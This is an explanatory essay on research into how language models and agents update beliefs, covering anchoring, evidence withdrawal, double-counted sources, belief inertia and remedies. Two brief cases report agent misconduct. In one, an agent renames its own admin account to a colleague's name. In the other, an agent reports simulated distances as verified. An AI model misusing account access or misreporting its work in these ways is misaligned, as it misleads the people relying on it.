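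Even with the filter, the average error was no lower than for fresh estimates. In this setting, it would be simpler never to show the model its earlier estimate. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of omission on real conversations with GPT-5.2 and three open models. Removing all the earlier replies modestly lowered the quality of new ones, according to a GPT-5 judge. Replacing each reply with a one-sentence summary often worked as well as keeping the full text, or better. In one conversation, a user asked for code that used a different method from before, and the model carried over a setting that suited only the old method. When its previous reply was removed, the model wrote the code correctly.

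### Do larger models do the same?

The intensive-care study tested eight open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, and it tested the two interventions only on Qwen3-8B. Experiments on other tasks suggest that size alone doesn't remove the problem.

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, asked models which of two latitudes was right for a city. They then gave each model advice, supposedly from a second model with a stated accuracy, and asked it to answer again. The original answer was visible in some trials and hidden in others. Gemma 3, with 12 billion parameters, changed its answer in 13.1% of trials when it could see the original and 32.5% when it couldn't. When the advice was blank, seeing the original left its confidence 21 points too high, even though it had received no new information. GPT-4o and the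 reasoning model o1-preview were also more likely to keep their answers when they could see them.

The effect disappeared when the researchers told Gemma that the visible answer came from another model. It therefore seems to depend on the answer being labelled as the model's own, not just on its presence in the text. Labelling an earlier estimate as another model's might weaken its influence, but neither prompt in the intensive-care study did this.

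When advice disagreed with Gemma's original answer, Gemma lowered its confidence 2.6 times as much as Bayes' rule required if that answer was hidden, and 2.0 times as much if it was visible, after subtracting the boost in confidence from seeing it. A model can therefore be overconfident in an answer because it has already given it, and still overreact to the next objection.

Mistakes in a model's history can also make it less accurate in general. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) had models keep a running total, adding one number from a list at each turn. They planted wrong totals in the record of earlier turns and scored only whether the latest addition was correct, so a wrong starting total did not count against the model. Accuracy at the hundredth turn still fell as the share of planted errors rose, even in Kimi-K2, DeepSeek-V3 and the largest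 Qwen3, which all have more than 200 billion parameters.

Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering were not affected, even when every earlier total was wrong. Their reasoning did not refer back to those totals. Zeng and Zhang had switched reasoning off, so their intensive-care results might have been different with it on. But a sum is much easier to redo from scratch than a judgement about a patient.

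The evidence on the strongest models is less controlled. In *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning*, Braitsch, Schmalbrock and colleagues (2026) gave 32 models twenty difficult blood-cancer cases in three rounds, with new test results available in each. Of 323 first diagnoses that were wrong or only partly right, 65.6% were still not fully right at the end. Claude Opus 4.5 corrected all six of its poor first diagnoses and Claude Opus 4.6 seven of eight, while Qwen3 Next (80 billion parameters) corrected one of fourteen.

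These failures may have causes other than the first diagnosis. The last round required a more precise answer, and the models requested only about a quarter of the information available in it. A model may also repeat a mistake because the same weights lead to it again. *Not All Test-Time Compute Is Evidence* (2026) makes this plausible. It compared models' immediate answers with their answers after full reasoning on the same questions, and found that the reasoning often ended in the same wrong answer.

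Direct tests for the effect in newer models have so far produced only weak evidence. Harshavardhan (2026), in *Self-Anchoring Calibration Drift in Large Language Models*, asked three models to elaborate repeatedly on their own answers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 became about 3 points less confident, while GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro showed no significant change. With only 15 questions per model, the test could easily have missed a moderate effect.

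A better test would make two copies of each blood-cancer case after the first round and remove the model's diagnosis from one. It could use the method from *Same Evidence, Different Answers* (2026), which replaces each of a model's earlier replies with a neutral acknowledgement of the same length and leaves the user's messages unchanged. In a related test on Qwen3-8B, the researchers hid only the passages where the model had committed to an answer. This helped mainly when the model was holding on to an earlier wrong answer.

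## Do models hold steady when evidence is withdrawn, repeated or irrelevant?

A model should also reverse an update when the evidence for it is withdrawn, and hold steady when new information is repeated or irrelevant. Suppose the model diagnosing the payment outage has read the vague log line and raised its probability that the database is read-only from 20% to 80%. If an engineer reports that the line came from an old log file, the model should go back to 20%. If instead a second dashboard displays the same line, or a colleague mentions that the office is moving next month, it should stay at 80%.

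### Withdrawing evidence and contradicting it

Withdrawing a claim removes it from the evidence without asserting the opposite. The engineer's report about the old log file only withdraws a claim. If the engineer had instead established that no such line appeared during the outage, the model's estimate should have gone to 5%, not 20%.

A conclusion can also remain correct after one of the reasons for it is withdrawn. *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?* (Park, Lim and Choi, 2026) tested this with a selection task. The rule is to choose the candidate who has priority or, if nobody has it, the one with the highest score. Candidates A, B and C score 7, 9 and 5, and B has priority, so the correct answer is B. The user then withdraws the statement that B has priority and asks again. The correct answer is still B, because B has the highest score. In a matching case, A and B swap scores,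 so the withdrawal changes the correct answer to A.

The researchers tested ten open-weight models with 4 to 32 billion parameters on this task and on adaptations of three existing datasets. In bAbI, the model uses reports of a person's movements to work out where they are. In FOLIO and ProofWriter, it decides whether a statement follows from a set of premises. Each model answered, read that some of the evidence had been withdrawn, and answered again with the whole conversation still in its context. The table gives average accuracy in percent, first when the models answered immediately and then when they wrote a brief reason before answering.

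| Task | Before withdrawal | Should stay | Should change | Should stay, with reason | Should change, with reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | 100.0 | 46.7 | 93.1 | 74.5 | 91.8 |
| bAbI | 76.1 | 64.5 | 56.4 | 79.8 | 80.1 |
| FOLIO | 63.1 | 30.9 | 81.3 | 53.5 | 80.9 |
| ProofWriter | 52.7 | 28.6 | 42.3 | 41.2 | 58.4 |

The selection task gives the clearest result, because the models almost never got the first answer wrong. On average they kept the correct answer in 46.7% of cases, but they differed widely, with Qwen3-32B at 97.8% and OLMo-3-7B at 0.2%. Guessing among the three candidates would get 33%, so OLMo was systematically ruling out the candidate who had lost priority. Some of the models' written reasons show the same mistake. In one case, candidate S lost priority but still had the highest score, 837. Gemma 3 27B left S out of the comparison and chose X, on the grounds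 that X's 774 was the highest score.

This is the opposite of the anchoring in the intensive-care study. A model that kept its earlier answer would have got nearly all of these cases right. Being asked the same question twice may also suggest to a model that its first answer was wrong. Repeating the question without withdrawing any evidence would show how large this effect is.

Results on the logic datasets are harder to interpret because the models' initial answers were often wrong. In FOLIO and ProofWriter, whenever the correct answer changes, it changes to "unknown", so a model that says "unknown" after any withdrawal will seem good at revising its answers. Some models instead treated statements that had lost their support as false. In one ProofWriter case, Qwen3-32B wrote that the statement could no longer be derived, then answered "false".

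Instructions helped little. In five of the models, an instruction to judge from the remaining evidence raised accuracy on the "should stay" cases by an average of 3.2 points across the four datasets. On the selection task the gain was 8.6 points, but a general request to answer carefully produced a gain of 7.0.

Fine-tuning worked much better when models were tested on the dataset they were trained on. It raised Qwen3-14B's score on the selection task's "should stay" cases from 17.1% to 99.8%, and the five models gained an average of 32 to 53 points, depending on the dataset. But models trained on the selection task gained only 2 to 6 points on the other three datasets. This is probably because the correct answer after a withdrawal in the selection task is always the highest scorer, so a model can learn to pick that without learning anything about withdrawal.

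### Why a test needs cases that call for no change

In the selection cases where the answer should have changed, OLMo-3-7B was right 98.9% of the time and Llama-3.1-8B 96.8%. In the cases where the answer should have stayed the same, Llama kept the correct answer 91.1% of the time and OLMo almost never did. A test made only of cases where the answer should change would still rank OLMo higher, and would reward any model that changes its answer after every update. Park and colleagues point out that ReviseQA, an earlier benchmark, removes premises only when the removal changes the answer. A test made only of no-change cases would give full marks to a model that never changes its answer.

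Accuracy needs to be reported separately for cases where the model should change its answer and cases where it shouldn't. OLMo's average across the two is 49.5%, about the same as that of a model that never changes its answer. *Belief Revision* (2024) also found that models that were good at updating often did worse where no update was needed. In an event study, the placebo event is the case where no update is needed.

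### The logical standard for revision

Logicians have a formal account of what should stay the same when beliefs change. The AGM model takes its name from Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who published it in 1985. It represents beliefs as a set of sentences that includes everything that follows from them. A sentence is either in the set or out of it, with no probabilities. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) explains, contraction removes a sentence, expansion adds one and removes nothing, and revision adds one while removing enough to avoid a contradiction. Revision combines the other two:

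*K* \* *p* = (*K* ÷ not-*p*) + *p*

Revising a set of beliefs to include *p* means first giving up "not *p*", a step called contraction, and then adding *p*. When evidence is withdrawn, only contraction is needed, so a model should drop the claim that the evidence supported. The models that answered "false" when support disappeared had in effect carried out a revision, because they also adopted the claim's negation.

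The AGM postulates are rules for rational belief change. Suppose a model believes that the database is read-only and the network is healthy, then learns that the outage began at 9:40.

- Success: the model now believes that the outage began at 9:40.
- Consistency: its beliefs don't contradict one another, provided the new sentence doesn't contradict itself.
- Inclusion: it adds nothing beyond what follows from its old beliefs and the new sentence. It may not also conclude that a software update at 9:38 was to blame.
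- Vacuity: if the new sentence is compatible with its old beliefs, it keeps them all, including the belief that the network is healthy.
- Extensionality: logically equivalent sentences have the same effect.

*AGM-Bench* tested seven models against these rules in 2,400 invented scenarios. It added rules for repeated revision and a rule called Preservation, which protects unrelated beliefs. All the models satisfied Success and Consistency at high rates but systematically violated Inclusion and Preservation. Over repeated revisions, they kept retracted information and dropped beliefs that the new evidence didn't affect. Two reasoning models, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, handled single revisions better but deteriorated faster over repeated ones.

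The high scores on Success are less reassuring than they look, because a model that believed every message would get a perfect score. Success requires a reasoner to accept whatever it is told, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it the most controversial of the basic postulates for revision.

### Counting one source three times

Suppose three news sites report that a factory will close. A reader initially thinks the closure is 50% likely, and each site's reports are right 65% of the time, so one report has a likelihood ratio of 65/35, or 2.7 decibans. If the sites investigated separately, the three reports add up to 8.1 decibans, and the reader's estimate should rise to 86%. If two of the sites reprinted the third's article, the estimate should rise only to 65%, because raising it to 86% would count one source three times.

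Many real cases lie between these extremes, because reporters may share a source but also make some of their own mistakes. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) calculates the exact weight of three agreeing reports from one source. The correlation here measures how strongly the reports tend to be right or wrong together.

| Correlation | Weight, in independent reports | Correct belief, starting from 50% |
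|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 86% |
| 0.3 | 1.70 | 74% |
| 0.6 | 1.27 | 69% |
| 1 (pure copies) | 1.00 | 65% |

Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, ran a copy detector on 200,000 English news articles and matched 18.9% of them to a near-copy from another outlet. They then tested how models respond to copies, using 80 false claims about invented people. Each model saw either one report of a claim or three identical reports from different outlets, and had to say whether the claim was true. In a third version, a note said that the three reports were reprints of a single wire story. The table shows how often each model accepted the claims.

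| Model | One report | Three copies | Three copies with note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 6% | 71% | 74% |
| phi4 (14B) | 21% | 90% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 0% |

The models' mistake was to accept a claim more often after seeing three copies of a report than after seeing one. This increase was large in the two small models and not statistically significant in the Gemini models. Accepting a claim wasn't itself a mistake, since the models had no way to tell these claims from true ones about invented people. A true-or-false answer can exaggerate a small shift in belief, but phi4's acceptance still rose from 33% to 96% when it could also answer "unsure".

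The small models seem to respond to the number of outlets as well as the number of copies. When all three copies came from the same outlet, Llama accepted none of the claims. Gemini 2.5 Pro overcorrected when given the note, and accepted none of the claims either. Three reprints still amount to one report, and it had accepted 64% of the claims based on a single report.

Telling a model to count each source only once can also make its answers worse. Shao and colleagues gave models six reports from two sources and told them how reliable the reports were and how strongly they depended on one another. When each source's reports were independent, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed the instruction in all 744 cases, and their probabilities got worse because they discarded two useful reports from each source. The instruction also hurt Claude Haiku 5.5 when the reports were independent, but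 it helped when they were pure copies. Kawada and Kellis warn that the opinions of AI agents need a similar discount, since three agents that share a model family or a collection of documents may provide much less evidence than three independent opinions.

### News that adds articles without adding evidence

More news can also raise a forecast when it favours neither outcome. Lu and Zhang (2026), in *The Corroboration Illusion*, had small open models forecast 500 yes-or-no questions, of which only 15% turned out "yes". Without news, Qwen2.5-7B gave an average probability of 33% for "yes". After it searched an archive of real articles from before the forecast date, its average rose to 49%, and its Brier score worsened from 0.159 to 0.250. The news made it slightly better at ranking likely events above unlikely ones, so it got some useful information from the articles, but it also treated coverage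 as a sign that the event would happen.

The average forecast rose from 20% with no articles to 46% with three to five. Events that attract more coverage may be more likely, which could justify part of this rise. But it can't justify the response to articles that the researchers wrote to give equal weight to both sides. Five of these raised the average forecast by 3 to 7 percentage points, depending on the forecaster. This differs from counting one source three times, because a balanced article contains no net evidence.

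The named publisher of an article also made almost no difference to the models' forecasts. When the researchers wrote articles favouring "yes", the average forecast rose by about 21 points whether they labelled the articles as coming from a major news agency or an obscure website.

Forecasting separately from each article and taking the median improved the Brier score on real news from 0.250 to 0.222, which was still worse than the score without any news. Taking the median prevents the forecast from rising merely because more articles point the same way, but it also leaves out the extra confidence that independent reports should add. If three independent reports each justify a forecast of 65%, the median is 65%, but the correct forecast is 86%. All the models tested had 7 or 8 billion parameters, so larger ones may handle news better.

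### Clues that are relevant but too weak

*MuSeToM* (Chan, Chung and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can recognise when a clue is too weak to change someone's mind. Its 2,415 items are about a character's belief, so they measure the standard of evidence a model applies to others, which may differ from the one it follows itself. In one story, Noor believes her cappuccino contains oat milk. She has good reason to change her mind if the foam tastes of almonds, but not if she merely notices a carton of almond milk nearby. Human annotators decided which clues were sufficient.

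The models accepted sufficient clues far more reliably than they rejected insufficient ones. The gap was 74 percentage points for Phi-3-Medium, 69 for GPT-4o and 46 for MiniMax-M2.5, which had the best overall accuracy of the 18 models on this task. Models had more difficulty with weak clues than with irrelevant ones. In matched pairs with the same story and sense, they judged both clues correctly 26.7% of the time when a sufficient clue was paired with a relevant but weak one, and 47.4% of the time when it was paired with an irrelevant one.

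The carton is still some evidence, though. If it were worth 5 decibans, Noor should go from 10% to about 26% on almond milk, and a model might reasonably describe that as a change of belief. The multiple-choice version of the task helps to distinguish this reasonable answer from an error. In 25.9% of cases with an insufficient clue, models answered that Noor would be uncertain, which is defensible. In 49.4%, they chose the new belief, treating a weak clue as decisive.

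Step-by-step reasoning made little difference on average. In eight models also given a distracting clue, it raised the rejection of weak clues by 2.4 points and lowered the acceptance of good ones by 2.1.

### Can training teach a model when to stay put?

*When Should Models Change Their Minds?* (Xu, Xu et al., 2026) uses the BeliefTrack benchmark to test how models respond to redundant, corrected and irrelevant information. In one of the benchmark's two tasks, a hidden rule determines which triples of numbers are allowed. The model gets a list of candidate rules, for example, that the numbers ascend, that their sum exceeds 10, or that the largest and smallest differ by at most 5. It then sees a series of triples, each labelled as allowed or not, and after each one it must name every rule that still fits.

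| Triple | Allowed? | Rules that still fit |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 8, 1 | No | Ascending; differ by at most 5 |
| −1, 7, 8 | Yes | Ascending |
| 4, 5, 6 | Yes | Ascending |
| Correction to −1, 7, 8 | No | Differ by at most 5 |

The triple 4, 5, 6 is redundant, and a wrong answer after it counts as a Failed Stay. The correction brings back a rule that the model had eliminated, and a wrong answer after that is a Failed Update. A Failed Isolation is a wrong answer after an irrelevant remark, such as an appeal to authority or a complaint about time pressure, when the model would have answered correctly without the remark. The other task works the same way, with possible faults in an electrical circuit instead of rules and instrument readings instead of triples.

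The researchers first tried a prompt that spelled out the correct procedure. They then tried reinforcement learning, rewarding a model according to how much its list overlapped with the correct one. These are the failure rates for Qwen3.5-9B, in percent.

| Version | Rules: Stay | Rules: Update | Rules: Isolation | Circuits: Stay | Circuits: Update | Circuits: Isolation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
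| Original | 47.0 | 60.0 | 83.7 | 43.2 | 62.7 | 95.4 |
| With prompt | 49.0 | 69.0 | 81.4 | 47.4 | 63.5 | 81.4 |
| Trained on rules | 6.0 | 8.0 | 18.6 | 20.0 | 21.4 | 34.9 |
| Trained on circuits | 31.0 | 34.0 | 41.9 | 12.1 | 15.9 | 16.3 |

The scoring is strict because a case counts as a failure if any of three runs goes wrong. If the runs were independent, a 47% failure rate would mean that about 19% of single runs failed. A case can also count as a Failed Stay even if the model didn't have the right list beforehand, so some of these failures may be mistakes in logic rather than changes of belief.

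Failures became more common as redundant triples accumulated and as the delay before a correction grew. The intensive-care model rarely revised its beliefs when given the same measurements again, but this test was easier because the repeated measurements were identical. A redundant triple is new to the model, which must infer that it changes nothing.

Training reduced failure rates by 70.9% on average across two models and both tasks. It also carried over from one task to the other far better than the fine-tuning on withdrawals did, probably because both tasks require eliminating possibilities and restoring them after a correction. Irrelevant remarks also caused fewer failures after training, although the training cases contained no such remarks.

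Xu and colleagues acknowledge that a model that learns to ignore such remarks could filter too much and become less responsive to legitimate feedback. Appeals to authority did the most damage in BeliefTrack, where they add no evidence because the triples or readings already determine which answers fit. During a real outage, however, an engineer's opinion usually is evidence, and a model that had learned to disregard it might also ignore a warning that the log collector was broken.

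## Do agents act on evidence that contradicts them?

An agent can keep acting for many steps on a belief that its own observations contradict. In one simulated software company, an agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code, then copy the code and start a server. The agent, logged into the company chat as an administrator, renamed its own account "Alex Turner" instead of looking Alex up. It then wrote a question addressed to Alex but sent it to someone else. For the remaining 81 turns, it reported that it was waiting for a reply. The run ended with nothing copied and the account still misnamed.

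In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) report that an agent waited 81 turns for Alex to answer a question because it falsely believed Alex had received it. Two of the agent's observations contained evidence of the mistake, but the agent never reacted to them. Alex's silence was also evidence against the belief. Suppose a colleague who has the message replies with a 5% chance each turn, and one who doesn't have it never replies. Each silent turn then provides only about 0.2 decibans of evidence against the belief, but 81 of them add up to 18 decibans. An agent that was 95% sure at the start should have been 23% sure by the end.

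### What happened to the evidence in 95 failed runs

To find out how common this is, the researchers had Claude annotate 95 other failed runs from six multi-agent systems, mostly on question-answering tasks. A separate copy of Claude read each run in full and recorded where the error began, whether anything before the failure contradicted it, and how the agents responded to any contradiction.

In 68 of the 95 runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the failure. In 41 of these, the evidence was in an agent's input but no agent mentioned it. In 19, an agent acknowledged the evidence and carried on unchanged. For instance, one agent assigned to verify a list of gyms noted that the distances were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified. Agents acted on the evidence in only 7 runs. In the remaining run, presumably no agent saw the evidence, since this was the only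 other category.

Noticing a problem didn't lead to a full fix either. An agent or a tool flagged something wrong in 29 of the 95 runs, and there was some response in 34, usually a new plan or another attempt. None of these responses fully removed the error, and only four removed part of it. The new plan typically changed the next action but still relied on the belief that had caused the agent to loop, so the agent began looping again in another form.

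Resetting the agent to an earlier point would often not have fixed the problem. Claude judged that a reset to just before the error would have been enough in 35 runs. In 56 others, the fault was in the plan, the task description or the stopping rule, which the agent would have followed again after the reset.

### What a sample of failures leaves out

These figures don't show how often agents ignore contrary evidence, because the sample contains no successes. Suppose 1,000 runs contain evidence against an error, and the agents use it and recover in 900 of them but ignore it and fail in the other 100. A researcher who collects only the failures will find that agents ignored the evidence every time. Even the failed runs in this sample contain signs that agents recover from some errors. In most of the 11 runs where Claude placed the error later than human annotators had, the humans had marked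 a real mistake that the agents went on to repair, and a different mistake caused the failure.

Ignoring the evidence may not have caused all of these failures. In about 16 of the 29 runs from one system, Magentic-One, the model provider's content filter blocked a request and ended the run, and the software around the agents then produced the final answer.

The coding also treats evidence as either present or absent. A line that provides 2 decibans of evidence and one that provides 20 could both count as contradicting a belief, and an agent may have been right to continue after the weaker one. Claude knew that every run had failed, which could have made an ambiguous line look like a clear warning.

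Only Claude's coding of where the error began has been checked against human judgment; its coding of the ignored evidence has not. For 88 of the runs, human annotators had already marked the step whose correction would have prevented the failure. Claude chose the same step in 40 runs and came within one step in 52. It chose a later step in 11 runs and an earlier one in 37, as expected, since it was looking for the first departure that led to the failure. On the shorter runs, which had a median of nine steps, it came within one step 66% of the time, well above the 31% expected for two steps picked at random from a nine-step run.

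### Failing to update and failing to look

An agent can also miss contrary evidence because it never looks for it. In their study of cloud diagnosis, Riddell and colleagues distinguished this problem, anchoring, from failure to update. In their example of failure to update, a model blames Redis, a fast data store, for discarding data. A later query shows Redis working normally, but the model still blames it in its final answer. In their example of anchoring, a model settles on high memory use and never considers the network or the disk, even though there are alerts about both.

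GPT-5 looked for both errors in 3,073 diagnoses by six open models. The table shows how often it found them under three ways of working.

| Way of working | Failure to update | Anchoring |
|---|---|---|
| All the data at once, no queries | 0.1% | 3.5% |
| Alternating reasoning and queries | 4.7% | 23.8% |
| Planning first, then carrying out the plan | 12.7% | 18.0% |

The failure-to-update rate is low in the first row because a model that receives everything at once has almost no later evidence to ignore. The rates in the other two rows are lower than the 60 failed runs out of 68 in which agents saw contrary evidence and did nothing, but the figures aren't directly comparable because all 68 of those runs contained contrary evidence. The percentages here cover every diagnosis, including those in which nothing contradicted the model. To compare the studies, we would need to know how many of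 the cloud diagnoses contained a contradiction.

Anchoring probably also hides some failures to update. A model that considers only one explanation has little reason to run the query that would refute it, and if it never runs that query, researchers can't see whether it would have ignored the result. When the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 alternated between reasoning and queries, it used its tools to explore the system in only 23.4% of cases.

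Two of the researchers checked 30 of the labelled diagnoses by hand and report very high agreement (a kappa of 0.92, where 1 is perfect). But at the rates in the table, 30 diagnoses would include only about two failures to update, so the check provides little evidence about how reliable that label is.

Most of the diagnoses were wrong. GPT-5 found that the model relied on evidence too weak for its claim in 70% to 85% of cases, depending on how the model worked. Accepting a conclusion too easily was therefore a much more common problem in this setting than keeping one after contradictory evidence.

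### Belief inertia

Unlike the previous two studies, *Seeing Isn't Believing* (Wang, Leong and colleagues, 2026) measured the agent's belief when the contrary evidence arrived. Its agents carry out household tasks in a simulated home described in text. An agent may read that a knife is on the table in front of it, then reason that it still needs to find a knife and search elsewhere.

The researchers collected 100 such cases from two trained agents and measured the relevant belief at three moments in each. Each time, they added a yes-or-no question to the agent's history, such as whether the key was in the box, and compared the scores the model gave to "yes" and "no" as the next token. They then subtracted the result of the same comparison without the history, to remove any general bias toward one answer.

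1. Before the action that produced the observation, the agent leaned neither way.
2. After the action, but before the agent had seen the result, it held a strong and false belief about what had happened.
3. After the observation, the belief moved slightly toward the truth but was still on the wrong side.

The researchers call this belief inertia. The agent under-reacts to evidence against a new belief, which it formed by assuming what its own action would do. The waiting agent may have made the same kind of error if it assumed that sending a message meant Alex had received it.

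Because of the subtraction, a model can be on "the wrong side" and still think a true statement is likely. If it would say "yes" with 90% probability without a history and 80% with one, the measure counts it as leaning toward "no". A negative score on a true statement shows only that the history pushed the model away from the truth. The researchers also picked cases in which the agent's reasoning had ignored the observation, so the 100 cases don't show how common belief inertia is.

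Next, the researchers added a correct description of the current situation to the end of the history. The measured beliefs moved to the correct side, and both agents completed more of the tasks. The agents could therefore act well on correct information. It is less clear why they had not used this information before, because the description also repeated the overlooked fact in the most prominent place in the text.

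### Estimate, verify, update

Under the proposed remedy, the agent writes three things before each action: an estimate of what its last action should have led to, a check of that estimate against what it observed, and an updated short account of the situation. This account replaces the full history in the next step. In the knife example, the agent might write that it expected an empty table, that the observation mentions a knife, and that the knife is therefore on the table.

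The table shows the percentage of tasks completed in three simulated environments, first without the routine and then with it. The trained agents had not practised these kinds of task.

| Agent | ALFWorld | VirtualHome | ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2, prompted only | 47.6 → 49.8 | 12.8 → 13.6 | 57.8 → 60.9 |
| Qwen2.5 (3B), trained on examples | 50.7 → 56.7 | 20.0 → 34.4 | 13.7 → 45.3 |
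| Qwen2.5 (3B), reinforcement learning | 70.8 → 79.1 | 24.8 → 36.0 | 52.8 → 70.8 |

The routine helped in every case, but the large gains came from a small model trained to use it. DeepSeek V3.2, a far larger model that was only given instructions, gained one to three points. Adding a few lines to a strong model's prompt is therefore unlikely to produce the larger gains.

Extra reasoning doesn't explain the gain. When DeepSeek V3.2 had to reflect on its progress several times instead of following the routine, it wrote slightly more than it did with the routine but completed fewer of the ALFWorld tasks (46.3% compared with 49.8%). The shorter context may explain part of the gain, since a model may find the relevant fact more easily in a shorter text. For the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, replacing the history with the written account cut the average number of tokens per task from 1,213 to 893.

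The estimate is supposed to record what the agent expected before it looked, but in the formulas that define the routine, the agent's input already includes the new observation when it writes the estimate. The agent could therefore report what it has just read as its expectation, and the verification would reveal no discrepancy. Withholding the observation until the agent has written the estimate would prevent this.

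### A record that something else checks

In that routine, the agent checks its own account. *Beyond Memory* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) adds a separate check in a system called PoS (Progression of States). PoS keeps a structured record of the things that matter to the task, their current condition and how they are connected. In the payment outage, the record might show that payment depends on the order service and that the database is read-only. Each such entry has a source and a degree of confidence. The record also lists what the agent still has to find out and do.

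After each observation, the agent proposes changes to the record. A second component, the Belief Sentinel, looks for entries that contradict one another or the evidence and reports them to the agent. The agent revises the record before acting again.

PoS also watches for what the researchers call belief trapping, in which the agent stays busy without getting anywhere. Over a window of recent steps, it calculates

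health = 1 − *P* × max(*S*, *R*)

where *P* is the share of open questions or unfinished goals that have stayed open throughout, *S* is the share of steps without progress, and *R* measures how often the same situation recurs. The system calculates the product separately for questions and for goals, and uses the larger one. For the agent waiting to hear from Alex, *P* and *S* would both soon reach 1 and health would fall to 0. PoS would then bar the agent from repeating the useless step and require it to find new evidence or change something relevant to the task.

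One of the four benchmarks used to test PoS consists of 103 faults in cloud software. The table gives the percentage of those faults that each model diagnosed correctly.

| Model | Full history | PoS | PoS without the check | PoS without trap detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 24.3 | 38.8 | 31.1 | 34.0 |
| Kimi-K3 | 36.9 | 51.5 | 48.5 | 46.6 |
| GLM-5.3 | 32.0 | 49.5 | 47.6 | 42.7 |

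All three models improved by about 15 points or more. The check on the record contributed eight of the 103 diagnoses for Qwen3.7-Plus, three for Kimi-K3 and two for GLM-5.3. Detecting traps contributed five to seven. The Sentinel runs on the same model as the agent, so it may miss the same errors, and an independent model might catch more. With Qwen3.7-Plus, PoS used about 1.8 million tokens per fault, five times as many as the plain agent.

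An external record can also help with the problem of resets. *Failure Recovery via Belief Updates and World Modeling for Long-Horizon Agents* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that undoes failed repairs but keeps the evidence from them and uses it to lower the priority of related ideas. Across 113 computer tasks, the same agent scored 5.1 points higher overall with this system than without it.

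### Three places where evidence can be lost

Evidence can fail to change an agent's behavior because the agent doesn't notice it, notices it but doesn't believe it, or believes it but doesn't act on it. These failures need different fixes, and the record of a run rarely shows which one occurred.

The 41 runs in which no agent mentioned the evidence look like failures to notice it, though a model can take account of something without writing about it. The models in the maze experiment, for example, settled on a move long before stating it. The 19 runs in which an agent acknowledged the evidence could fit either of the other two explanations. The agent that wrote "simulated" may have doubted that this mattered, or it may have known that the distances were worthless and reported them anyway. In the household tasks, the belief measurements rule out the third explanation for most cases, since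 the agents' beliefs hardly moved, but they don't show whether the agents missed the evidence or doubted that it mattered.

Forking the run when the evidence arrives would help to separate all three. For the waiting agent, this is when the chat window first shows the wrong recipient. One copy of the agent sees the real window, and the other sees a placebo with the recipient hidden. The experimenter then duplicates each copy, asks the duplicates who received the message and how probable it is that Alex has it, and discards them. The original two copies continue running so that the experimenter can observe what they do.

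| Where the evidence is lost | Names the recipient correctly | Belief compared with placebo | Next actions | Change that should help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not noticed | Often not | No difference | Keeps waiting | Repeat the line from the chat window |
| Noticed, not believed | Yes | Moves too little | Keeps waiting | Confirm that the window is accurate |
| Believed, not acted on | Yes | Moves far enough | Keeps waiting | Point out that waiting can't work |

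The last column matters most, because the question about the recipient may itself make the agent look back at the window. A correct answer shows that the agent can find the fact, but not that it had noticed it unprompted. If repeating the line changes the agent's behaviour, the agent probably hadn't paid enough attention to it the first time. Repeating an irrelevant line in another copy would show whether repetition alone has an effect. Confirming the source should help an agent that doubts the evidence, as it helped some of the models that showed self-doubt when interrupted.

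An agent that believes the evidence may also have good reason not to act. In the payment outage, a model that is 60% sure the database is at fault might be right to delay a restart that would disconnect every customer. The experimenter therefore has to specify in advance how bad each outcome would be, to establish the probability at which the agent should change course. The experimenter should also choose which runs to include when the evidence arrives, before anyone knows whether they will succeed, so that the study measures how often agents ignore contrary evidence.

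## Do models make the same errors as people?

An agent that waits 81 turns for a reply, despite evidence on its screen that the message went astray, resembles a stubborn person. Since the 1960s, psychologists have measured how far people revise their beliefs, and researchers now give several of the same tasks to language models. Similar errors can have different causes, though, and a remedy that works on people should work on a model only if the cause is the same.

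### Bags, chips and conservatism

Ward Edwards, the psychologist who did most to establish conservatism, described a task with two bags of poker chips. One bag holds 70% red chips and 30% blue, and the other holds the reverse. The experimenter picks a bag by tossing a coin, then draws twelve chips, putting each one back before drawing the next. Eight are red and four are blue. The participant has to estimate the probability that they came from the mostly red bag.

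Each red chip is 70/30, or 7/3, times as probable if the bag is the mostly red one, and each blue chip favours the other bag by the same factor. The four blue chips cancel four of the red ones, which leaves

likelihood ratio = (7/3)⁸ × (3/7)⁴ = (7/3)⁴ ≈ 29.6

The prior odds are even, so the correct probability is 29.6/30.6, or about 97%. People typically answered between 70% and 80%. The sample provides 14.7 decibans of evidence, but these answers reflect only 3.7 to 6, and the lower figure is what a single red chip would justify.

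Edwards (1968), in *Conservatism in human information processing*, summed up such results by saying that people need two to five observations to revise their beliefs as much as one observation warrants. Phillips and Edwards (1966), in *Conservatism in a simple probability inference task*, found that this error didn't depend on the prior and stayed constant as the data accumulated, but became smaller when each chip was less informative.

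### Why do people revise too little?

In the 1960s, psychologists had three explanations for why people revise their beliefs too little. People may misjudge the evidence, thinking that a red chip is weaker evidence about the bag than it really is. They may judge each chip correctly but combine the chips badly. Or they may do both correctly and then hesitate to report an extreme number. Du Charme (1969), in *A Response Bias Explanation of Conservative Human Inference*, reviewed the evidence for the first two and tested the third.

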